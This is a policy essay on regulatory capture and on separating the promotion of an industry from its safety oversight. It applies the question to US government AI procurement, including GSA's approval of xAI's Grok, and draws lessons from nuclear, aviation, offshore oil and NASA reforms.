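Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had his own reasons for cutting the Pentagon's testing staff and creating a board that can waive safeguards. But AI companies also profit when the government buys quickly and checks lightly, so people may naturally suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. That suspicion is sometimes reasonable, and the approval of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, invites it most. But an office may also favour a company's product because doing so serves the office's own goals, and that problem needs a different remedy.

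### What counts as capture

The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Companies would often rather have rules that keep out rivals than a subsidy, which attracts new firms that want a share of it. The board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not let a new major carrier start up since 1938. Stigler also found that in the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits for lorries where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries.

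Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Daniel Carpenter, who also led the research on drug deadlines, and David Moss of Harvard Business School object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They say a researcher should define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong, and demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The researcher must also show that the industry deliberately worked for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that an industry had a motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove capture.

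Carpenter and Moss admit that this test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely document their attempts to influence a regulator, but they think false accusations are more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, so abolishing the regulator would make things worse. Companies can use their influence to keep out rivals or to loosen rules, and Carpenter and Moss call the second corrosive capture. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for an AI office because most vendors want a quick and easy safety gate, though a large vendor might like an expensive one that small rivals can't afford to pass.

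Industry can influence regulators without offering money or jobs. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the industry. They are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. A former software engineer in an AI office may find a famous laboratory's researchers more convincing than a lawyer for benefit claimants. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the companies had deliberately created that influence for their own gain and it harmed the public. An official's sincere belief in AI doesn't meet that test, even if it is mistaken.

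### Why two regulators are harder to buy

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives a reason to divide a regulator's powers. In its model, regulators are self-interested and may hide what they learn about a company in return for a bribe, such as a future job. The government can prevent this by rewarding them for reporting what they learn, but the reward has to match what the company would pay for their silence.

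Suppose a chatbot has a security fault. Hiding it is worth $10 million to the vendor if the chatbot's advice is sound, but only $4 million if the advice is dangerous, because dangerous advice would limit sales anyway. A regulator who checks both security and advice knows how much her silence is worth. If the advice is sound, she can demand up to $10 million, so the government has to offer her at least as much to keep her honest. A regulator who checks only security doesn't know whether the advice is sound. To be sure the vendor accepts, she can ask for no more than $4 million, so the government can keep her honest for much less.

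The result depends on the regulators keeping their findings from each other and making only offers that the company is certain to accept. A security regulator who gambled on asking for $10 million would cost the government more. Regulators who don't pool their findings can also miss a danger that arises from two faults together. Dividing powers can even increase corruption. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) cites earlier work in which several officials each set their own bribe and together extract too much.

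Hiriart and her co-authors apply the idea to safety checks before and after an accident. Large bribes are harder to hide than small ones, so a company can more easily bribe an inspector who handles both stages, because it can spread out the payments. A separate investigator might uncover both the company's carelessness and its deal with the inspector. Canada's transport department set air safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes until worries about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. Under the same principle, an official in an AI office who approved a claims-sorting system could not lead the inquiry into the claims it lost.

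In both models, the temptation to be lenient comes from the company. If two reviewers go easy on a tool because the minister they both work for wants it in service, neither has made a deal with anyone, and keeping their findings separate won't prevent the leniency.

### Does the diagnosis fit AI offices?

Most of the weak checks in US agencies don't come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. NASA kept using a high-impact tool without finishing its independent review, but nobody has shown that a vendor wanted it to. The head of a claims division wants her backlog cleared whoever wrote the software. Under M-25-21, the agency, not the vendor, has to follow the safeguards. If anyone captures the reviewer, it is likely to be a colleague in the same agency.

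The public interest is also hard to define here. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could measure it by what Congress has put into law. But much of the policy on government AI is in memos, which call for both adoption and safeguards. An office that skimps on testing to raise uptake is neglecting one instruction to satisfy another. Companies may have lobbied for the adoption goals, in which case researchers would have to look for capture in the White House or Congress.

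Auditors could look for capture by comparing how an office treats different products. An office that just wants more AI would probably be as lenient with tools its own staff built as with tools it bought, and would welcome a cheap new competitor, whereas an office that serves a particular vendor would probably be harder on the competitor and keep favouring the vendor even after its adoption target was removed. If checks weakened before a company had any dealings with the office, the company probably wasn't the cause. To show intent, auditors would need emails, meeting records or draft rules that a company had written.

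The distinction matters because the usual remedies for capture would do little for the claims division. If a government published its officials' meetings with vendors, made officials wait before taking jobs with them, and paid for its own tests, the division head would still have her backlog and would still sign. She needs a different target or a reviewer who can refuse her. But dropping the target would not reduce the influence of a vendor that had already won over the reviewer.

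### Where vendors could gain influence

In August 2025 GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of approved AI vendors. OpenAI charged agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Agencies could try rival products for almost nothing, which helps them choose. But vendors presumably hope to earn the money back. If 10,000 employees come to rely on a chatbot and the vendor later charges $10 a month for each, the agency will owe $1.2 million a year, and it may find the chatbot as hard to give up as other agencies found Microsoft's government cloud. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares these deals to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are not really free.

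An AI office that measures its success by its number of users benefits immediately from a $1 licence. The vendor wants customers and the office wants uptake, so they can agree on a deal without either having influenced the other. These deals are therefore poor evidence of capture, although they could still weaken safety review.

Staff movement is just as hard to interpret. Governments need people who understand AI models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make them. These hires may know better than anyone how the models fail, or they may go easy on a past or future employer. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecoms regulator who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, joined a company she had regulated. They find capture plausible in her case but don't treat the job as proof. A useful check for AI offices would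 be whether tools approved by officials who later joined the vendor needed more corrections than tools their colleagues approved.

Vendors also supply much of the evidence about their own products. M-25-21 lets an agency give its test data to the vendor and accept the results. Dudley points out that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who verify their security claims. Drug companies also pay for the FDA's reviews, but their fees go to the agency, and the reviewers work for the government. An assessor who depends on the vendor for future work has more reason to be lenient.

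Some industry influence is public. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to several parts of GSA's draft standard clause for AI contracts, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA incorporated some of the public comments and issued a policy for immediate use in October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The companies clearly acted with intent, but allowing open-source models would give agencies more choice, whereas a regulator captured in Stigler's sense would have excluded them.

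### How Grok got onto the list

Officials had doubts about Grok well before GSA dealt with it. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) cites people who said that in November 2024 the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it had not found in some other models. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok. Officials there thought its guardrails were weak and that xAI hadn't tried hard enough to break its own model.

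GSA's leaders met xAI in early June 2025, around the time Musk and President Trump fell out in public. Grok then began producing antisemitic posts, and GSA backed out of a deal that had been close, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* (2025), drawing on reporting by Wired. When GSA approved the three other companies in August, it told FedScoop that a model's absence was not a final decision and that it gave every provider the same due diligence.

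Later that month, Wired published emails in which GSA's leadership demanded that staff add xAI's products to the list. The instruction reportedly came from the White House (Engadget, *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*). GSA announced the deal on 25 September. Any agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027, and GSA (2025) said xAI would train staff and offer an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions. In the press release, Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" (Axios, *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*, 2025).

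GSA's safety team reviewed Grok 4 before the deal and found it suitable under the agency's guidelines, according to *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Yet GSA didn't offer Grok on its USAi platform, and by early 2026 a GSA team had sent top officials a much harsher report. It said Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added safeguards the model complied too readily with users' requests. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can be acceptable with safeguards and dangerous without them.

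The Journal's sources said GSA officials were under orders in early 2026 to put xAI's logo on USAi. In late February the site displayed the logo but offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates every model and had "followed established procedures". He also said it was determined to keep Grok on schedule.

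Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned that month. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. Johnson only pointed reporters to a post praising his staff, who he said had faced "impossible situations". A Pentagon spokesman called xAI a national champion and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

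The Pentagon had its own reasons to want Grok. xAI had agreed to let the military use it for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic refused to do with Claude. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games. But testers found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data a model relies on. In March, Senator Warren's office (2026) asked in a letter whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing.

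### Does the Grok case meet the test?

The emails are good evidence of pressure from above. GSA staff had let the deal drop, and their leaders revived it after an instruction that reportedly came from the White House. Whether this moved policy away from the public interest is more debatable. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the administration's own AI policy should rule Grok out. But a place on GSA's list only makes a product easy to buy and doesn't exempt any use of it from M-25-21's safeguards. GSA's staff also kept the model off USAi for months after the deal.

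The main gap in the evidence is what part xAI played in the decision. Its meetings with GSA show that it wanted a contract, as any vendor would, but not that it asked the White House to overrule anyone. Musk was the public face of the administration's cost-cutting drive until May 2025, so he had the connections to ask. His quarrel with Trump makes it less likely that the White House did him a simple favour, though the two could have made up by August. The White House might also have wanted every major American model on the list.

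xAI doesn't seem to have gained much business from the approval. Reuters looked at more than 400 federal AI uses that named a vendor and found Grok or xAI in three, according to AIChief. Agencies were evidently free to prefer other products.

Warren asked the Pentagon for its messages with Musk and xAI about the classified deal. Investigators would need GSA's and the White House's messages with them from August 2025. If xAI pressed officials to override the testers and they did, the case would probably meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. If the White House acted for its own reasons, stricter rules on contact with vendors would have made no difference. In that case, GSA's testers would have needed the authority to keep a model off the list until they were satisfied with it.

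## What happened when promotion and safety regulation were separated?

GSA's testers worked for the same leaders who wanted Grok on the approved list. Governments have sometimes dealt with this kind of conflict by taking safety regulation away from the body that promotes an industry. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974 and for offshore oil after 2010, and Japan did it for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. For aviation, Congress made a smaller change in 1996, cutting back the regulator's legal duty to promote the industry.

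### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one, as Christopher Carrigan recounts in his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012). The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress was responding to these safety concerns, not to any one accident, and the oil shortage of 1973 had also made it want one agency to lead energy research.

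The NRC opened in January 1975 with much of the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. It thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Moving the reviewers to a separate agency had not changed their work enough in four years.

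Practice changed more after the accident. The NRC stationed inspectors at every plant and tightened its rules on operator training, and the plants' owners set up an institute to inspect one another. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. The timing suggests that the accident improved safety more than the reorganisation did, though a regulator that still answered to the promoters might have responded less firmly.

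### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 to regulate air safety and to encourage and develop civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the dual mandate might have led the FAA to put the industry first. That October, Congress removed language about "promoting" aviation from the statute, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted* says the change left the FAA responsible only for promoting safety.

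The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* did not move promotion to another agency or even to another unit of the FAA. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend the text to require changes in the FAA's organisation or functions. In the 1997 edition of the U.S. Code, one section of the aviation law was still headed "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce."

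Flying became much safer in the years that followed. The FAA says its partnership with airlines and manufacturers, begun in the late 1990s, helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent in a decade. The partners pooled data on near misses and agreed on fixes, so some of the improvement came from working more closely with the industry, and the new wording of the law probably had little to do with it.

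Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had certified the plane in March 2017. Democratic staff of the House transportation committee spent eighteen months investigating and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

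The staff say the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing, whose employees acted as the FAA's representatives and judged whether the company's designs met the FAA's rules. In 2016, one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. The concerns never reached the FAA, and both problems contributed to the crashes. In Boeing's survey of the representatives that November, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

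Career officials also documented cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's request, overruled the agency's own experts, who had judged a Boeing design unsafe and contrary to the rules. When the FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff in late 2019, 49 per cent thought the agency would not address safety concerns. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent thought there was too much outside influence and that it was affecting safety. The survey took place after the crashes, when morale was presumably poor, and there is no comparable survey from before 1996, so it can't show whether the change in the law made the culture better or worse. It does show that a promotional attitude can persist long after the legal duty to promote has gone.

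The committee's staff call this regulatory capture. Their evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test than the evidence about Grok does, because it includes a company asking for particular decisions and getting them. But capture doesn't explain everything that went wrong with MCAS. In a simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents and never told the FAA. Even a wholly independent regulator might have missed the danger if it had relied on Boeing for information.

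The FAA's rules were also inadequate. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had followed them in developing MCAS. The committee's staff said that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system needed repair. An agency could likewise follow M-25-21's procedural safeguards and still deploy an unsafe AI system.

### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Within a month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

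The revenue staff moved to a separate office by October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took another year, because the same people and procedures served both. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. The reorganization divided the work by function but kept all three bodies in the Interior Department.

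There was plenty of evidence that MMS had been too close to the industry. The department's inspector general found that staff in the revenue division had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies, and that staff in a Louisiana office that oversaw drilling had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. One employee there said that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the companies' staff all their lives. Moving those inspectors to a new bureau would not have removed these personal ties.

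Carrigan argues that politicians and commentators were too quick to blame the combination of jobs. MMS was created to repair a damaging split. Before 1982, one agency handled offshore leasing and another supervised the leases. Congress's appropriations committee complained that the division "often caused problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The supervising agency also collected royalties so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year.

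MMS combined leasing and safety but kept revenue collection well apart from both. The revenue staff mostly worked near Denver and the offshore staff along the Gulf coast. The two groups came from different professions and used computer systems that were not fully linked. Revenue collection was the weaker half of the agency, which is not what one would expect if MMS had neglected safety to raise money. From 1986 to 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore management. Some of the revenue division's problems came from too much separation, because the offshore staff didn't pass on companies' corrected production figures.

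Critics also objected that MMS could keep some of the money it collected, which seemed to reward it for lax regulation. Carrigan points out that this money came from rent on leases not yet producing oil, so approving more drilling would have reduced that rent. Congress fixed the amount MMS could keep in any case.

Carrigan's argument about revenue is convincing. The relationship between leasing and safety is harder to defend, because the same division handled both, and he accepts that they could conflict. But he thinks politicians decided which job took priority. In 1995 Congress offered companies relief from royalties to encourage drilling in deep water. In 2006 it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. MMS officials testified at 35 congressional hearings between 1998 and 2009, not counting budget hearings, and by Carrigan's count none of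 them dealt with safety regulation. The offshore division's budget fell by 38 per cent in real terms over the fifteen years to 1997, and its staff dropped from almost 1,100 to 853. He argues that a regulator with no other job would have faced the same pressure and might have behaved much the same way.

A separate safety bureau might at least have complained more loudly. A bureau with its own director and budget can warn Congress about a lease sale without criticising its own colleagues. When the Pentagon cut its separate testing office, outsiders noticed within days. Carrigan accepts that separation could protect officials from some political pressure. His evidence shows that combining the jobs was not the sole cause of MMS's failures, but it doesn't show how much combining them contributed.

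The split did not quickly fix safety regulation. Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not resolved long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. Any improvements are also hard to attribute to the split, because the Interior Department issued stricter rules on well design and companies' safety management in the autumn of 2010, a year before leasing and safety were separated, and Congress later provided more money for inspections.

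The government has now reversed the most important part of the reform. On 10 July 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). The department says in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* that the merger will improve coordination and reduce duplication, which were also the arguments for creating MMS. It has promised to keep all existing protections and safety standards (Department of the Interior, 2026).

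*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that several Democratic lawmakers have asked the auditors to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between development and safety. The administration also wants to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while adding seabed minerals to their work. If inspections decline, researchers will struggle to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused the decline.

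### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. An inquiry by Japan's parliament later called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

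In August 2011, the government first planned to merge the safety agency with an advisory commission and put the merged body under the environment ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, set up in September 2012, was stronger than that plan. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its own commissioners decide independently. Many of its staff came from the old agency, but the law restricts their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. This rule addresses a conflict of interest that reorganisation alone would not, because an official who expects to return to the industry ministry has a reason to avoid annoying it.

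The new authority has been much tougher than the old agency. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by September 2013 none was running. The authority's new standards came into force in July 2013, and every reactor had to meet them before it could restart. The first did so in August 2015, and only fourteen had restarted by the end of 2025. Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, spent twelve years in review before the authority approved it. In 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga on the west coast, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

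Of the four reforms, Japan's came with the clearest change in a regulator's behaviour, but also with the most other changes. Parliament let the authority apply new standards to old reactors, which its predecessor had no power to do. Public opinion had turned against nuclear power, and courts and local governors kept some approved reactors shut. Even the old agency might have become strict under those conditions, although the industry ministry would have been urging it to hurry.

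### Do regulators with several jobs perform worse?

Four cases can't show whether combining jobs usually harms regulators, so Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office had rated 1,062 government programmes. Carrigan took the part of each rating that measured whether the programme had achieved its goals, and averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money.

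He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as making grants or providing services. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
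| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The agencies with mixed jobs scored about nine points lower than the other agencies as a group. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if the two groups performed equally well. The gap remained at about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' budgets and political leanings, and again when he compared agencies within the same department.

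Mixed agencies, which combine regulation with other duties, averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest of their work, so both seemed to suffer equally. Under the simplest version of the multitask model, these agencies would neglect safety by moving effort to their other duties, and their regulatory programmes should have scored worse. The results fit better with the idea that mixed agencies are confused or hard to manage.

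Carrigan tested that idea with a survey of federal employees. Staff in mixed agencies were less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, and agencies with clearer goals scored better. But clarity explained only part of the gap in scores between mixed agencies and others. Scores also varied with the kinds of work an agency combined. Agencies that provided services directly alongside other work scored about eleven points lower, while those that mixed research with other programmes did no worse than the rest.

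Carrigan's measure has an obvious weakness because a White House office was grading the government's own work. He found that agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher under Bush. An agency about as conservative as the Interior Department scored roughly eleven points higher than one about as liberal as the Labor Department, a gap larger than the penalty for combining jobs. He adjusted for this, but such a strong political effect makes the scores harder to trust as a measure of performance.

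A more serious problem for anyone designing an AI office is that most of the 38 mixed agencies were not promoting the industries they regulated. An agency can run a grant programme and enforce an unrelated rule without any particular conflict between the two. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is more relevant. It reports that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. A Chief AI Officer faces this conflict when they have to encourage a claims division to use AI and then stop it from using a particular tool.

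The comparison also provides little evidence about what would happen if a government split an agency up, because Carrigan compared different agencies and couldn't follow the same agency before and after a separation. Politicians may give several jobs to one agency because the jobs depend on each other, as leasing and safety did offshore. Such jobs could be hard to do well under any structure, and dividing them between two agencies might add the difficulty of coordination. Carrigan has since spoken of the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster (Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation*, 2018).

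### Why reforms after a disaster look successful

Reforms that follow rare disasters tend to look successful even if they do nothing. Suppose an industry has a 5 per cent chance of a major accident each year, however its regulator is organised. If the government splits the regulator in two after one such accident, there is a 60 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without another, and the split will appear to have worked.

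A disaster also brings attention, money and new staff. Inspectors become more careful, companies fear prosecution, and legislators pass rules they would have rejected a year earlier. All of this happened after Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, and most of it would have happened without a reorganisation. These effects may fade as the public loses interest, so an early evaluation of the reorganisation would be too favourable.

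Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments usually split the regulators in the worst condition, so a new safety agency may compare badly with others for years because it inherited weak staff and old rules. The NRC at the time of Three Mile Island could be an example. Carrigan points out that if politicians had already broken up the worst mixed agencies, the ones that remained would be better than average, and his own comparison would understate the harm of combining jobs.

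Researchers would learn more from reorganisations that did not follow an accident. Norway separated offshore safety from its petroleum directorate in 2004 without a disaster prompting it. The American merger of 2026 is another candidate, although the planned staff cuts complicate the comparison. In both cases, researchers should track frequent events, such as inspections, small leaks and injuries, and measure the time taken to fix known faults, because major accidents are too rare to show a difference within a decade or two.

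### Does a separate regulator become too cautious?

A regulator with no duty to promote an industry gets the blame for an accident and little credit for the electricity, oil or flights that its approvals make possible. This puts it in the position of the nervous office described earlier, which refuses systems that would do more good than harm. Critics of the NRC say it has treated American nuclear power this way.

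In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump blamed the NRC for the slowdown in new reactors. According to the order, between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that the NRC tries to protect people from the most remote risks without regard for the drawbacks of doing so.

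Review has been slow and expensive. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. The NRC then took about three and a half years to complete its technical review, finishing in August 2020.

The count of reactors is limited evidence about the effect of safety regulation. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen new reactors. Companies finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the original budget. Owners abandoned two more in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never began serious construction on the other ten. Strict rules may have raised the cost of building, but the twelve unfinished reactors already had NRC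 licenses.

Delaying a reactor that a company would otherwise have built can cause deaths that a regulator considering only radiation would not count. A large 1,000-megawatt reactor, running 90 per cent of the time, produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution and accidents from European power generation killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour for coal and about three for gas. On those figures, each year's delay would cause nearly 200 deaths if coal replaced the reactor's output and around 20 if gas did. Modern American plants are cleaner than the European ones in that study, so the true numbers would be lower.

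Japan provides some direct evidence. After its reactors closed, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that this led to at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident itself had caused. The new regulator was only partly responsible, since the reactors had begun closing before it existed and the public did not want them back, but its long reviews extended the shutdown.

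Congress has tried to correct the NRC's caution without making it a promoter again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that it regulates efficiently and does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society. The NRC is therefore meant to consider the benefits the public loses when it refuses an application, but Congress does not score it on how many reactors it approves.

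Trump's order goes further, requiring the NRC to make a final decision within eighteen months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and to reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason. Faster review may not have required either the order or the dismissal. In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's design less than two years after accepting the application, and it did nearly all of that work before the order.

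The eighteen-month limit resembles the FDA's deadlines, and auditors could check whether it leads to the same rush of approvals as the deadline nears. There are only a few applications a year, so they may need a long time to find out.

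## Should the two jobs be split, and how far?

Creating a new regulator, as the United States and Japan did for nuclear power, is the most drastic way to separate promotion from assurance. A government can also keep both jobs in one AI office and change how it judges the office's performance, or choose something in between. Titles matter less than who appoints the reviewer of AI tools, who pays for the review, who can overrule it, and what the public can see.

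### Five arrangements, from weakest to strongest

Real arrangements vary, but these are typical designs:

| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who can override | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office scored on uptake and safety | The office checks its own tools | The office | Head of the office | Two scores, at best |
| Two officials in one agency | Head of the agency | The agency | Head of the agency | Often just that both posts exist |
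| Reviewer with a separate reporting line and budget | Head of the agency or a central headquarters | A budget the promoter doesn't control | Head of the agency | Refusals and overrides, if the rules require it |
| Central assurance body that can stop a deployment | A minister or the cabinet | The central budget | The minister or cabinet | Decisions and test results |
| Outside auditor or statutory regulator | The legislature, or the government for a fixed term | The legislature, or fees set by law | A court or a new law | Full reports |

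The ranking is by independence from the promoter, not by power. An auditor such as the GAO is very independent but can't stop an agency from using an AI system, whereas a statutory regulator can.

Real offices often fall between two rows. Australia has two officials but no stated way to settle their disputes. At GSA, as Langevin describes it, a request to waive a safeguard goes to both the Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders from across the agency. The Chief AI Officer co-chairs that board, so its review is not a fully independent second opinion.

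Paired measures, one for uptake and one for safety, are the easiest option because nobody has to change jobs. But if the government adds the two scores together, an office can make up for poor safety by signing up more users. The government would do better to count only users of tools that passed their tests and still met the standard six months later. The office also shouldn't supply its own safety figure, because if it is scored on the faults it finds, it has an incentive not to look for them.

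The office is unlikely to fix that measure unprompted. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the multitask model to US agencies with several goals. He argues that agencies could invent better measures of the goals they neglect, but that their history, sense of mission and professional culture often hinder this. In an AI office, people hired to spread AI would have to spend money on finding out how often it goes wrong. Paired measures therefore work best when an outsider measures safety, which is a small step towards splitting the jobs.

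### The engineers who could refuse NASA a waiver

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Investigators blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous replacement but, according to Warwick, found a broken safety culture in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

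The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a standard. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

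A manager who wanted to launch with a part outside its limits would then have to persuade an engineer who gained nothing from an on-time launch. Under M-25-21, by contrast, the official who waives safeguards is also the agency's chief promoter of AI. Copying NASA would mean giving somebody else the power to waive safeguards and a budget to investigate requests. The board also told NASA to report its progress to Congress every year, so that the reform would not depend on NASA's enthusiasm.

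NASA put its technical authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. SpaceRef reports that a task group that reviewed the changes thought this met the board's intent. One of the agency's administrators explained in ASK Magazine, a NASA journal, that programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. Without separate lines of command, he wrote, "one imperative or the other must dominate". The most serious disputes go to NASA's top management, which hears both arguments before it decides.

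Two decades later, this separation did not prevent trouble with Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule. NASA reports that propulsion faults extended a 2024 test flight from the planned eight to fourteen days to 93, and that it then brought the capsule home without its crew. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), an independent investigation team found that the desire to keep two different crew vehicles had influenced discussions of risk, sometimes putting the programme's viability ahead of safety. The Space Review quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as admitting that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

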